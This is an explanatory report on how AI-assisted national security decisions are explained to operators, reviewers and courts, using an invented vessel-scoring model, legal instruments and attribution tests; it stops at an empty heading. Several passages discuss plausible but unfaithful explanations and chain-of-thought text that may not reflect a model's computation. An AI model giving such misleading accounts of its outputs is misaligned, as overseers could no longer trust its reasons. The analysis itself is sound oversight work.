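# Explaining AI-Assisted National Security Decisions to Operators and Oversight Bodies

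## What a decision rationale is, who reads it, and why secrecy complicates it

National security agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to score ships and travellers for risk, to pick out objects in surveillance footage and, lately, to draft intelligence reports. When an official acts on one of these outputs, other people will want to know why. A *rationale* is the set of reasons given for a single AI output or for a decision that relied on it. The *operator* is the person who uses the output to decide or act, such as an analyst, screening officer or commander. A *reviewer* is someone inside or outside the agency with legal authority to approve the decision beforehand or check it afterwards. The *oversight body* is the institution the reviewer works for, such as an inspector general's office, a parliamentary committee or a court.

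Suppose a fictional model, with invented numbers, screens cargo vessels for inspection. It starts each vessel at −5.5 and adds 2.0 if the ship's transponder went silent for a time, 0.5 if the ship recently changed owner, 1.5 for a suspicious port history and 2.5 for a match with intercepted communications. The total, z, is in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), and the formula 1/(1 + e^−z) converts it to a score between 0 and 1. A vessel with all four features has a total of 1.0 and a score of 0.73, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the model flags it.

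The score ranks vessels, and 0.73 does not mean a 73 per cent chance that this ship is smuggling. It could be read that way only if someone had compared past scores with what inspectors found aboard and shown that about 73 in every hundred vessels scoring near 0.73 were smuggling. Nobody has done so in the invented example.

Because the model only adds, anyone who holds the weights can work out what happens when one input drops out and the other three stay:

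| Input (invented model) | Added to log-odds | Score without it | Still flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with intercepted communications | 2.5 | 0.18 | No |
| Transponder gap | 2.0 | 0.27 | No |
| Port history | 1.5 | 0.38 | No |
| Recent change of owner | 0.5 | 0.62 | Yes |

The intercept match is classified and the other three inputs are not.

Nordic Warden is a real system of this general type. Ten northern European countries activated it in January 2025 after damage to a Baltic undersea cable, and it uses AI to calculate a risk for each vessel that enters one of 22 areas of interest. According to the UK government's *Joint Expeditionary Force activates UK-led reaction system to track threats*, the system's inputs include the position signals that ships broadcast, and its warnings go to all ten countries and to NATO allies. The people who receive these warnings have very different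 clearances.

### Four readers of the same reasons

The screening officer has to decide whether to send a boarding team, and wants to know what could make the flag wrong. It helps her to know that the flag depends on the transponder gap. If the gap turns out to be bad reception, the score falls to 0.27 and the ship is no longer flagged. The change of owner deserves little of her time, because the ship would be flagged even without it.

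The agency's internal lawyer cares less about the size of the weights than about where each input came from. The lawyer needs to know whether the agency had authority to use the intercept for this purpose, and whether port history is a proxy for something the law forbids, such as the crew's nationality. An outside reviewer, such as an inspector general, uses the case as a sample of the system and wants to know whether the model treats similar ships alike, how often its flags are wrong, and whether the recorded reasons are the ones that affected the score. A court hearing the shipowner's complaint has to rule on this one detention. The owner is best placed to rebut the reasons for it but may not see the most important ones. What an agency must legally tell each reader depends on the country and the legal power the agency used.

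Machine learning researchers reached a similar view. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) argues that we should ask to whom a system is interpretable, and sorts the people around it by role. Roles are a reasonable start, but *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) objects that a person's role does not determine what they know. It distinguishes formal, instrumental and personal knowledge, each of which may concern machine learning, the subject matter or the surrounding setting. A screening officer who spent ten years at sea will interpret "transponder gap" differently from one who came from passport control, even though they have the same job title.

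A secret rationale still has readers. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, found in *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020) that the US executive branch often writes out reasons for classified decisions with the officials who carry them out, future administrations, foreign allies and a notional public in mind. She argues that giving these reasons improves and constrains decisions, though less than giving public reasons would.

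### Kinds of system and kinds of explanation

The vessel model is a scoring model. Scoring models and classifiers turn a set of inputs into a number or a label, and they can be far bigger than this one. The US Department of Defense, for instance, uses computer vision to find threatening activity in thousands of hours of drone footage, as Deeks wrote in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*. Whatever the model's size, the agency has a single output to explain and at least knows what the inputs were.

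When a language model writes an assessment, its output is an argument that already includes reasons. In April 2026 Michael Ellis, deputy director of the CIA, said that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reported his assurance that the AI "coworkers" planned for analysts would not do their thinking for them. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described the report as the work of AI with no human involvement. Whether an analyst was involved matters to a reviewer, who can question an analyst who chose the sources and weighed the judgments but has only the reasons in the model's text if nobody did.

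Agents are AI systems, usually built on language models, that call tools. They search databases, run code or hand tasks to other programs, and choose each next step based on the results. The Defense Intelligence Agency is building a platform that connects language models to internal documents and some of its older datasets. GovCIO Media reported that interest in autonomous agents is strong at the agency, and that it must keep building ways to test and monitor them. Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) reports that the Pentagon is introducing Google's agents on unclassified networks first and plans to move to classified ones later. Suppose an agent investigated the invented vessel by querying a ship register, then an intercept database, and then wrote a memo. A rationale for that memo has to cover which searches the agent ran and how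 it interpreted the results, and the searches it didn't run may matter just as much.

Explanations also differ in form. A *feature attribution* gives each input a share of the credit for an output. In the invented model, the shares follow directly from the weights. The four inputs added 6.5 to the score, of which the intercept match supplied 38 per cent, the transponder gap 31, the port history 23 and the change of owner 8. A large neural network doesn't contain a list of these shares, so an attribution method has to estimate them, often by altering inputs and recording how the score changes. Two methods can produce different shares for the same output.

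A *counterfactual explanation* describes what change in the input would have changed the output. Without the transponder gap, the fictional vessel would have scored 0.27 and been cleared. This form suits an operator, who can check the gap. But it is selective, because removing the port history or the intercept match would also have cleared the vessel, and whoever wrote the explanation chose which change to mention.

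*Chain of thought* is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer. A hurried reader will take it for a record of the model's reasoning. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still miss the intermediate computations that influenced the output. It adds that researchers can check for this only through indirect measures, whose results vary by task and model.

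### Plausible reasons and faithful ones

*Faithfulness* is how closely a stated reason matches what produced the model's output. *Plausibility* is how convincing a stated reason is to a human reader, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the standard source for the distinction and criticizes researchers for repeatedly conflating the two.

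Suppose the screening officer's display gives "recent change of owner" as the reason for the flag on the invented vessel. An officer who has worked on sanctions would find this plausible, since ships that dodge sanctions often change hands. But the reason is unfaithful, because the change of owner contributed only 0.5 of the 6.5 and the model would have flagged the ship without it. The officer spends an hour tracing the sale, finds it innocent and releases the vessel, and nobody has looked at the gap or the intercept.

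Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that she takes to be the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because legal consequences follow from it. They also describe how such explanations can arise without any intent to deceive. A developer can train a separate component to write explanations, using examples written by people. The component then learns what people find convincing, but nothing guarantees that its explanations reflect the model's computation.

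An agency cannot confirm that an explanation is faithful to the model by asking experienced officers whether it seems sensible. Officers who already understood the model would not need the explanation, so their approval shows only that it is plausible. Better decisions do not confirm faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the explanations that look better and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresented how the model reached its answer.

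Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), treats plausibility as something the explainer has an incentive to pursue, and calls pursuing it an ethical issue. An agency defending a detention plainly has this incentive. Consumer lending is a civilian parallel, since US lenders must give their principal reasons for refusing credit. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) warns that if explanations are not required to be faithful, a lender could name an innocuous factor when it had actually based the decision on a protected characteristic.

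Faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies the model, so it leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that nobody will find a method that is strictly faithful everywhere. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. The invented vessel model can be explained with complete faithfulness only because its weights are the whole model.

A reason can be faithful on one reading and unfaithful on another. Shanklin, Biega and Němeček argue that a general requirement of accuracy doesn't settle what a list of reasons asserts. Suppose a notice to the shipowner names the three unclassified inputs and omits the intercept. The notice is right if it means that the flag depended on those three inputs, since the score would be 0.05 without them, but wrong if it means that they were enough for the flag, since they give only 0.18 on their own. The agency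 could defend the notice on the first reading while the owner, and probably most judges, understood it in the second sense. Tests of faithfulness differ partly in which reading they check.

### The double black box

Deeks calls the combined difficulty a "double black box" because the public cannot see into an agency that cannot fully see into its own AI model. In a Just Security article that preceded her 2025 book on the subject, she attributes the outer box, the agency's secrecy, to classification, congressional committees with small staffs and limited expertise, and courts that largely defer to the executive. The inner box is the AI system, whose users and even programmers generally cannot tell why it made a particular recommendation.

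The combination is worse than either part because democracies usually cope with secrecy by appointing people with clearances, such as committee members, inspectors general and judges, to look on the public's behalf. That arrangement assumes that somebody inside can answer their questions. If the official who relied on the model does not know why it flagged the ship, a reviewer with a clearance cannot learn the reason from that official. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) reports a 2026 lecture in which Deeks said that unlawful secret activity would become harder to spot once reviewers also had to work out whether an AI tool complied with the law. She also expected it to become harder to judge whether a policy was any good and to say who was responsible when it failed.

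In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, Patel (2025) highlights two practical problems the book identifies. Government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind a model, especially if a private contractor trained it. Legislators may not learn that officials used AI to produce an important intelligence report, and so may not know which incidents to investigate. Patel also sees a difficulty with Deeks's proposed remedies, which borrow from the rules for notifying Congress of covert action. Those rules assume separate, identifiable actions, but a battlefield system may run around the clock.

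Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box* reports that Martin Lederman of Georgetown University asked at the 2025 panel whether AI, if generally accurate, differs in kind from the secret techniques that agencies already use. He has a point for a model like the invented one, which has so few weights that a cleared reviewer can redo the sum, leaving only the older problem of government secrecy. But if a language model decides whether an intercepted conversation refers to this ship, the reviewer can still check the sum but can't see how the language model produced the input that carries the most weight. Lederman's point also depends on the AI being accurate, which is one of the things a reviewer is there to establish.

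Some of the opacity is commercial. Patel quotes Deeks's concern that companies may "resist sharing their data or algorithms with the government". An agency can negotiate access when it signs the contract, but it cannot negotiate away the opacity that comes from a neural network's mathematics.

### Usefulness, secrecy and faithfulness

A rationale should help its reader, protect what the agency may lawfully keep secret, and match what produced the output. Doing all three at once is hard in the case of the invented vessel. Giving the shipowner all four inputs and their weights is faithful and useful to him, but it reveals that the agency intercepted someone's communications about the ship. The three-input notice protects the intercept and gives him something to answer, but lets him believe that those inputs were enough to produce the output. Telling him only that there were "several risk indicators"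 is true and reveals no secrets, but gives him nothing he can use.

Full clearance solves only part of the problem. The screening officer may be allowed to see everything, but if the model that produces her scores has thousands of interacting inputs, a faithful explanation of one score could take pages, and any version short enough to use would leave things out.

How much the agency must withhold is debatable. Patel points out that the US government has released redacted opinions of its secret surveillance court about long-secret programs, and infers that agencies could publish more about their AI than people assume. Where information must stay secret, the agency will write more than one version of the same rationale. The shipowner's version, which gives three reasons, must still be true when read alongside the inspector general's, which gives four.

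## Finding out what must be explained, and to whom

An agency cannot decide how to explain an AI output until it knows who has a right to an explanation and what that explanation must contain. Few current rules specify this. Most instead require related work, such as testing a model or keeping a file on it, and these duties are easily lumped together as "accountability".

For the invented vessel model, a duty to explain a decision means telling a particular reader why this ship scored 0.73, for example that it would have scored 0.27 without the transponder gap. A duty to document means keeping records of, for example, where the port-history data came from. A duty to test means running the model on past voyages and counting its mistakes. A duty to warn might need only a label saying that a machine produced the score, and a duty to report might need only a yearly list of the screening models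 in use. An agency could meet the other four duties in full, and the screening officer would still not know which of the model's four inputs to check.

### The American rules before and after June 2026

From late 2024 until June 2026, the main American text was the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which the Biden White House issued to carry out a presidential memorandum, NSM-25. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". NSPM-11 does not name the framework, but the framework's scope section describes it as fulfilling a requirement of NSM-25, so there is little doubt that it was rescinded too.

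The framework applied to AI in national security systems, meaning government information systems that handle classified material or serve intelligence and military functions. It banned some uses and set extra requirements for "high-impact" ones, where an AI output is a principal basis for a decision that could seriously endanger things such as national security, civil rights, privacy or safety. One of its examples was labelling someone a suspected terrorist to decide whether they may enter the country. Before using AI for a high-impact purpose, an agency had to assess the risks in writing and test the system in realistic conditions. It also had to train operators on the system's limits and expected failures, and take steps against *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt.

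None of this required an agency to explain an individual output. Operators had to know in general how the system worked, which was useful but didn't tell them why it flagged a given ship. The government's own staff had the strongest claim to hear about a particular decision. If AI informed an adverse employment decision, such as a refusal of access to classified information, the agency had to notify the employee, as far as other law allowed. Where practicable, it also had to have a human reconsider the decision if someone disputed it. The employee still learned only that AI had played a part. The framework required no equivalent notice to outsiders, such as the owner of the hypothetical vessel.

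The framework's documentation duties were also limited. Agencies had to record the origin and quality of a model's data "to the extent practicable", and their policies had to require "appropriate documentation and reporting". But the framework only listed standardized documentation "for oversight purposes" among the tasks agencies should consider giving to oversight officials, so an inspector general could not have used it to demand a standard file on each decision.

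It was firmer on warnings and reports. Agencies could not circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI outputs without warning readers that it was. This rule covered the AI-generated CIA report that Michael Ellis described in April 2026 if no analyst contributed to it. The intelligence community's analytic standards, ICD 203, are a separate instrument. Each agency also had to send the president's national security adviser an annual inventory of its high-impact uses. An oversight official had to report to the head of the agency at least once a year, in unclassified form where practicable, and the agency had to publish as much of that report as secrecy allowed.

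NSPM-11 leaves commanders, directors and agency heads "responsible and accountable" for keeping AI use within the Constitution and privacy law. It also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines a reliable system as one that performs as required under given conditions, and a robust system as one that keeps doing so in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended operating conditions. A system is steerable if its internal behaviour can be shaped towards a set of objectives, and controllable if people can monitor its operation and outcomes and correct it. The memorandum does not mention explainability.

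The invented vessel model could meet all four definitions even if the screening officer saw only "0.73". It might perform well in both its home waters and unfamiliar ones. Engineers could adjust its weights, and a supervisor could watch its error rate and switch it off. The definition of controllability comes closest to requiring reasons, since an error is hard to correct when nobody knows its cause, but an agency could plausibly satisfy that definition by counting wrong flags.

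The earlier framework contained no duty to explain individual decisions, so the White House did not abolish one on 5 June. It did remove most of the related provisions, including the warning on AI-only analysis, the inventory and the annual oversight report. Both texts carry the same standard disclaimer that they create no right anyone can enforce against the government in court.

### Two readings of NSPM-11

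The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, holds that the memorandum mentions civil liberties without telling agencies how to protect them. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) contrasts it with the 2024 framework, which listed prohibited uses, high-impact uses and minimum practices. EPIC also objects to the memorandum's references to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because constitutional and privacy protections extend to noncitizens who count as US persons. That wording affects who is owed an explanation, since an agency that read it narrowly might conclude that it had to consider the interests of a citizen on a passenger list but not those of a permanent resident on the same list.

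In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz view the memo more favourably. Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, sees it as an attempt to pursue both speed and safeguards. He takes the standard to mean that a system is secure, that the agency tests it before deployment and monitors it in use, and that people can cut it off when it goes wrong. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change. He regards a human chain of responsibility as the right basis for governing military AI and notes that the Biden memorandum had one too. He questions whether anyone will trust this White House to carry out the policy. Both men want Congress to legislate.

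EPIC's argument is more convincing on the memorandum's current text, because the assurance Nguyen describes depends largely on testing methods and policies that the memorandum orders other officials to write. But Horowitz's point about responsibility is stronger than the memorandum makes it. A commander who has to answer for an AI-assisted decision needs to know the reasons for it, or the responsibility is only nominal. The White House did not draw this conclusion, although its own accountability clause supports it.

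### Missing documents, and rules that still stand

Two of those documents were due within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the Committee on National Security Systems were to issue one of them, a policy on governing AI in national security systems, "including implementation and reporting requirements". The other is a revision of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons. There is no public sign of either as of early October 2026. Officials may have finished one or both without releasing them, and the White House also ordered a classified annex for the same date. For now, agencies that run national security systems have no public, government-wide list of minimum practices to follow.

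The most likely template for the missing policy is OMB memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, because NSPM-11 calls for the policy to be as consistent with it as is appropriate. M-25-21 governs ordinary federal uses of AI and excludes national security systems. For high-impact AI, it requires testing before use, an impact assessment, human oversight and, where appropriate, timely human review and appeal for affected people. It contains no general right to an explanation. If the new policy copied it, the owner of the hypothetical vessel might gain an appeal but would have to argue it without knowing which facts about the ship led to the model's adverse result.

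Agencies' own rules fill part of the gap. The White House told agencies to revise their policies after the new guidance appears, so some existing policies probably remain in force. The Department of Homeland Security, which screens travellers and cargo, has already revised its AI policy, Directive 139-08, effective September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the directive covers national security systems and the department's intelligence offices. Officers may not rely solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches or seizures, and high-impact uses require human oversight. If the invented model belonged to this department, an officer who seized the ship on the score alone would break the rule. She would need another reason of her own, but the directive, as reported, does not require anyone to explain the model's score to her.

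The department's chief AI officer can waive any of these rules, including the bans on certain uses, if the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy and the technical and operational reasons for it are documented. Those reasons justify exempting a system but don't explain why it flagged a person or a ship. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the officer can grant waivers without independent review, notice to Congress or the public, or an expiry date. The 2024 framework was stricter on most of these points. Its waivers covered only the minimum practices and lapsed after a year unless renewed. The chief AI officer had to report each one to the national security adviser within three days, and departments had to publish a yearly count.

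Since 2020, "traceable" has been one of the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI. It calls for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, with transparent and auditable methods, data sources and documentation. This duty to make systems understandable to staff does not extend to giving reasons for each output. Its current status is uncertain. NSPM-11 neither repeats nor withdraws it. An order in early 2026 sought to make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, and Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* took this to imply that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

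A newer Pentagon instruction, in effect since 8 September 2026, requires documentation that can fall far short of an explanation. Teams that use AI to write software must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test it, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. If a coding assistant had helped build the invented vessel model, an investigator could identify the assistant from this record, but could not learn from it why the finished model flagged one ship and cleared another.

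Congress also included AI provisions for the intelligence agencies in the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which passed in December 2025 as part of the annual defence authorization. These provisions are harder to undo than any of the policies above because a president cannot rescind a statute by memorandum. But they concern how agencies manage AI, and they do not give a person flagged by a model the right to know why.

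### Weapons, and the software that recommends targets

Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 as deputy secretary of defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current version, from January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. It requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ..." and that their controls be readily understandable to trained operators.

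That definition leaves out decision-support systems, the software that ranks targets or recommends one to a commander. With these systems, a person chooses the target and a separate weapon strikes it. The directive's stated purpose is to reduce the risk of weapons failing and hitting something nobody intended, and for that purpose the human choice between the software and the weapon is the safeguard. But a commander with two hundred recommendations and no way to question them may add little protection. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific testing protocols for it.

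The 2024 framework left AI in weapons to Directive 3000.09 but applied to other military uses. It barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. When the White House rescinded the framework, it removed that rule for targeting software, which Directive 3000.09 had never covered.

The revised directive could close the gap, but NSPM-11 does not expressly require it to. The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities, and for consistency with its general policy, including the requirements on testing and accountability. It does not mention decision-support software. There is no agreement on what "autonomous weapon" means, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions over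 replacing them. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version of the directive, told NOTUS that its drafters meant it to adapt to new technologies. In the same article, a defence official places responsibility for any AI tool on "the human operator and the chain of command", which would include people who use decision-support software.

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a revision of its targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to strike. It did not announce the revision, and it has not released the document, which is unclassified. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV published Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine's new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a human initiating actions, and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".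 It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

This would change what an operator needs from a rationale. An officer who initiates a strike can read the reasons first and ask for more, but one who monitors a system that has already started needs to know, perhaps within seconds, whether there is cause to stop it. The doctrine acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" in relying on AI alone and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but according to NDTV it does not supply them. The contested chapter is about the future, but a Pentagon official responded by describing present practice, saying that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

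The Senate's defence authorization bill would go further than the directive by covering decision support. It would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to NOTUS, the text does not specify what that judgment would involve, and the bill had not reached the Senate floor in June 2026. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report autonomous-weapon incidents and share details of its safety testing with Congress. A committee could learn from this how a class of weapons performs, but not necessarily why a particular strike took place.

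### NATO, Britain and the rest of Europe

NATO's principles of responsible use, which the allies adopted with their first AI strategy in 2021, include "explainability and traceability". This principle requires AI applications to be appropriately understandable and transparent, with procedures for reviewing and validating them at NATO or national level. It is a political commitment. It does not specify who should be able to understand the applications, and "appropriately" leaves each ally to decide how much understanding is enough.

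The UK Ministry of Defence is more specific. Its 2022 ethical principles include "understanding", which requires the relevant individuals to appropriately understand AI-enabled systems and their outputs. The means of understanding them must be an explicit part of the design. Joint Service Publication 936, a 2024 directive on dependable AI in defence, turns these principles into instructions for the ministry's organizations. Because the principle covers outputs, a general briefing on how a model works would not be enough for an officer facing one puzzling score. But JSP 936 is internal defence policy, so it does not bind the civilian intelligence agencies, and a shipowner cannot rely on it to demand reasons.

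Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that relied on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They may then obtain from the organization using the system "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right depends on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which the EU is phasing in, and other EU or national law may restrict it.

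Article 2 then excludes most of the cases that matter here, because the Act does not apply to AI that a public or private organization uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because the use must be exclusive, a border force that used one model for both counter-terrorism and routine immigration checks could not rely on the exclusion for the immigration checks, and a traveller might then have a claim under Article 86. The owner of the invented vessel would have more difficulty making such a claim, even if the model were used for ordinary customs work, because the high-risk category for borders concerns risks posed by people.

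The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Governments that join must ensure that relevant information about AI systems with significant effects on human rights is recorded and available to authorized bodies and, where appropriate, to the people affected, in enough detail to contest a decision. This is close to what an inspector general or a shipowner would want. But the convention does not cover national defence, and a government need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. Those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law.

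### Whether military AI needs explanations at all

These instruments are mostly written on the assumption that explanations are desirable, and they differ in how much explanation they require. The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood questions that assumption in *Explainable AI in the Military Domain* (2024). He notes that the US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross both treat explainability as a relevant factor for autonomous weapons, and he argues that they expect too much of it.

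Wood argues that many autonomous weapons have no AI to explain, and that most military systems with AI use fairly simple models, which people can explain without much trouble. For the remaining, opaque systems, he thinks explanations mainly help the designers and troubleshooters who have to find faults. Operators in the field gain far less from them and depend more on training and on good teamwork between human and machine. Explanations may even do harm if operators take a system's ability to explain itself as a sign that it is unlikely to be wrong. Wood warns against overrating explainable AI in the military but does not oppose it.

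The claim that most military AI is simple has become less plausible. NOTUS relays reports that Anthropic's language model Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US operation against Iran. Language models are among the most opaque AI systems, and they now help identify targets. Wood was also writing mainly about weapons. An officer who has an afternoon to decide whether to board a ship can use reasons that a gun crew under attack would have no time to consider.

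A strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, early in the same war, bears on Wood's point about operators. NDTV gives an estimate of 120 children killed, and NOTUS reports that the US had labelled the school a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Neither article establishes that an AI system chose the target. If one had, a breakdown of the model's weights would probably not have helped, since the label was wrong before any model used it. Seeing the source's date might have prompted someone to check. The case partly supports Wood, because operators often need to know where the inputs came from more than how the model combined them. But the date of a source is part of a rationale, so the case also counts against giving operators no rationale at all.

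Wood's argument is weakest when applied to reviewers. An inspector general investigating a wrongful detention is looking for a fault after the event, and Wood accepts that explanations are valuable for that kind of work. His concern about false confidence is also harder to apply to reviewers, because they come to a case to question it. A government could therefore accept most of what he says about operators in combat and still require its agencies to be able to explain individual outputs to reviewers.

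Of the instruments below, only Article 86 gives an affected person a right to reasons for an individual decision, and it does not cover national security.

| Instrument | Reader | Required content | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 framework (US) | Operators, readers of AI-only analysis, agency heads, national security adviser | Training on limits, warnings, inventories, annual reports; notice of AI use to federal staff | Executive policy, rescinded 5 June 2026 |
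| NSPM-11 (US) | Chain of command | Reliable, robust, steerable and controllable AI; no reasons for individual outputs | Presidential directive to agencies; creates no enforceable right |
| OMB M-25-21 (US) | Agency officials, affected people | Testing, impact assessment, human review and appeal where appropriate | Binds civilian uses; excludes national security systems |
| DHS Directive 139-08 (US) | Department officials | Human oversight of high-impact AI; no arrest, search or seizure on AI output alone | Department policy; chief AI officer may waive it |
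| "Traceable" principle (US) | Relevant Pentagon personnel | Appropriate understanding of the technology; auditable methods and data | Department policy; present standing uncertain |
| Intelligence Authorization Act, fiscal year 2026 (US) | Intelligence agencies | Rules for managing AI; no individual right to reasons | Statute |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version (US) | Weapon operators and commanders | Understandable controls; scope for human judgment over force | Department policy, under revision; omits decision support |
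| April 2026 targeting doctrine (US) | Commanders and targeting staff | Targeting procedures; calls for ethical guidelines on AI without supplying them | Military doctrine, unreleased |
| NATO principle | Unspecified | Appropriately understandable and transparent AI | Political commitment |
| JSP 936 (UK) | Relevant individuals in defence | Appropriate understanding of systems and their outputs | Internal ministry policy |
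| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Affected person | AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Binding law; excludes purely national security uses |
| Council of Europe convention | Authorized bodies and, where appropriate, affected people | Enough information to contest a decision | Treaty for states that ratify it; national security exemption |

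## Checking the reasons given for a score or classification

When an agency must give reasons for a score or classification, someone should check those reasons against the model before anyone relies on them. The simplest check is a deletion test, in which the tester removes an input cited in the reasons, runs the model again and sees how much the score falls.

The invented vessel scores 0.73, above the threshold of 0.5 for flagging a ship. If one factor is removed at a time, the score falls to 0.18 without the intercept match, 0.27 without the transponder gap, and 0.38 without the port history, all below the threshold. Without the change of owner, the score is 0.62 and the model still flags the ship, so a rationale that names only that change fails the test.

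The tester can also do the opposite, keeping the named inputs and removing everything else. The intercept match, which caused the biggest fall when deleted, gives a score of only 0.05 alone. Adding the transponder gap raises it to 0.27. The smallest set of inputs that produces a flag is the match, the gap and the port history together, at 0.62. A rationale that names only the intercept match therefore passes the deletion test but fails this one. Researchers call the deletion test a test of comprehensiveness and the keep-only test a test of sufficiency. Before running either, the tester should establish whether the rationale is meant to be comprehensive or sufficient.

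Removing an input is easy to define here because each input is a yes or a no. A ship's speed can't be switched off, so the tester has to replace it with another value, such as zero or the average for the area. This replacement value is called a baseline, and the results of attribution methods depend heavily on it.

### Shapley values

Deletion measures each input separately, and the results don't add up to the score. On the vessel the four falls come to 1.47, about twice the score itself. An additive attribution method divides the score into shares that do add up. The best-known shares are Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed them as a common measure for explaining models, under the name SHAP. The share of input i is

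φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that does not include i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are present. The sum runs over every such set. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The second is the change in the model's output when input i is added to S.

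Four inputs can be added in 24 orders. The intercept match raises the vessel's score from 0.004 to 0.05 if it is added first, and from 0.18 to 0.73 if it is added last. Over all 24 orders, it raises the score by an average of 0.28. The average is 0.23 for the transponder gap, 0.17 for the port history and 0.05 for the change of owner. Together, the four averages account for the whole difference between this vessel's score and that of a vessel with none of the four features.

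Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive attribution has these three properties: the inputs' shares and the starting value add up to the output, an absent input gets no share, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes the same amount or more. But the proof assumes that "absent" has already been defined.

The vessel model is linear in log-odds, so with independent inputs the formula reduces to an input's weight multiplied by the difference between the ship's value and the average value. The input's share therefore depends on which ships are included in the average. Suppose the ship was sailing through a hypothetical strait where jamming silences 90 per cent of transponders, 2 per cent of ships have an intercept match, 20 per cent have a suspicious port history and 10 per cent have a new owner.

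| Input (invented model) | Share, compared with a ship that has none of the four | Share, compared with the average ship in the strait |
|---|---|---|
| Match with intercepted communications | 2.5 | 2.45 |
| Transponder gap | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Port history | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Recent change of owner | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Total | 6.5 | 4.3 |

The transponder gap drops from second place to last, although the ship and the model are the same and removing the gap would still clear the ship. Both columns are correct. The first shows why this ship scored higher than one with a clean record, and the second shows why it scored higher than its neighbours. But an officer who saw only the 0.2 would probably not check the gap.

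Consumer lenders face a similar choice. Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, which uses a form of Shapley value to pick the reasons given for refusing credit. It compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, and the bank's illustration used a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each predictor. Shanklin and colleagues favour a profile close to the approval line, because the notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them. By the same reasoning, an agency should compare a flagged ship with ships that the model only just cleared.

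### Integrated gradients

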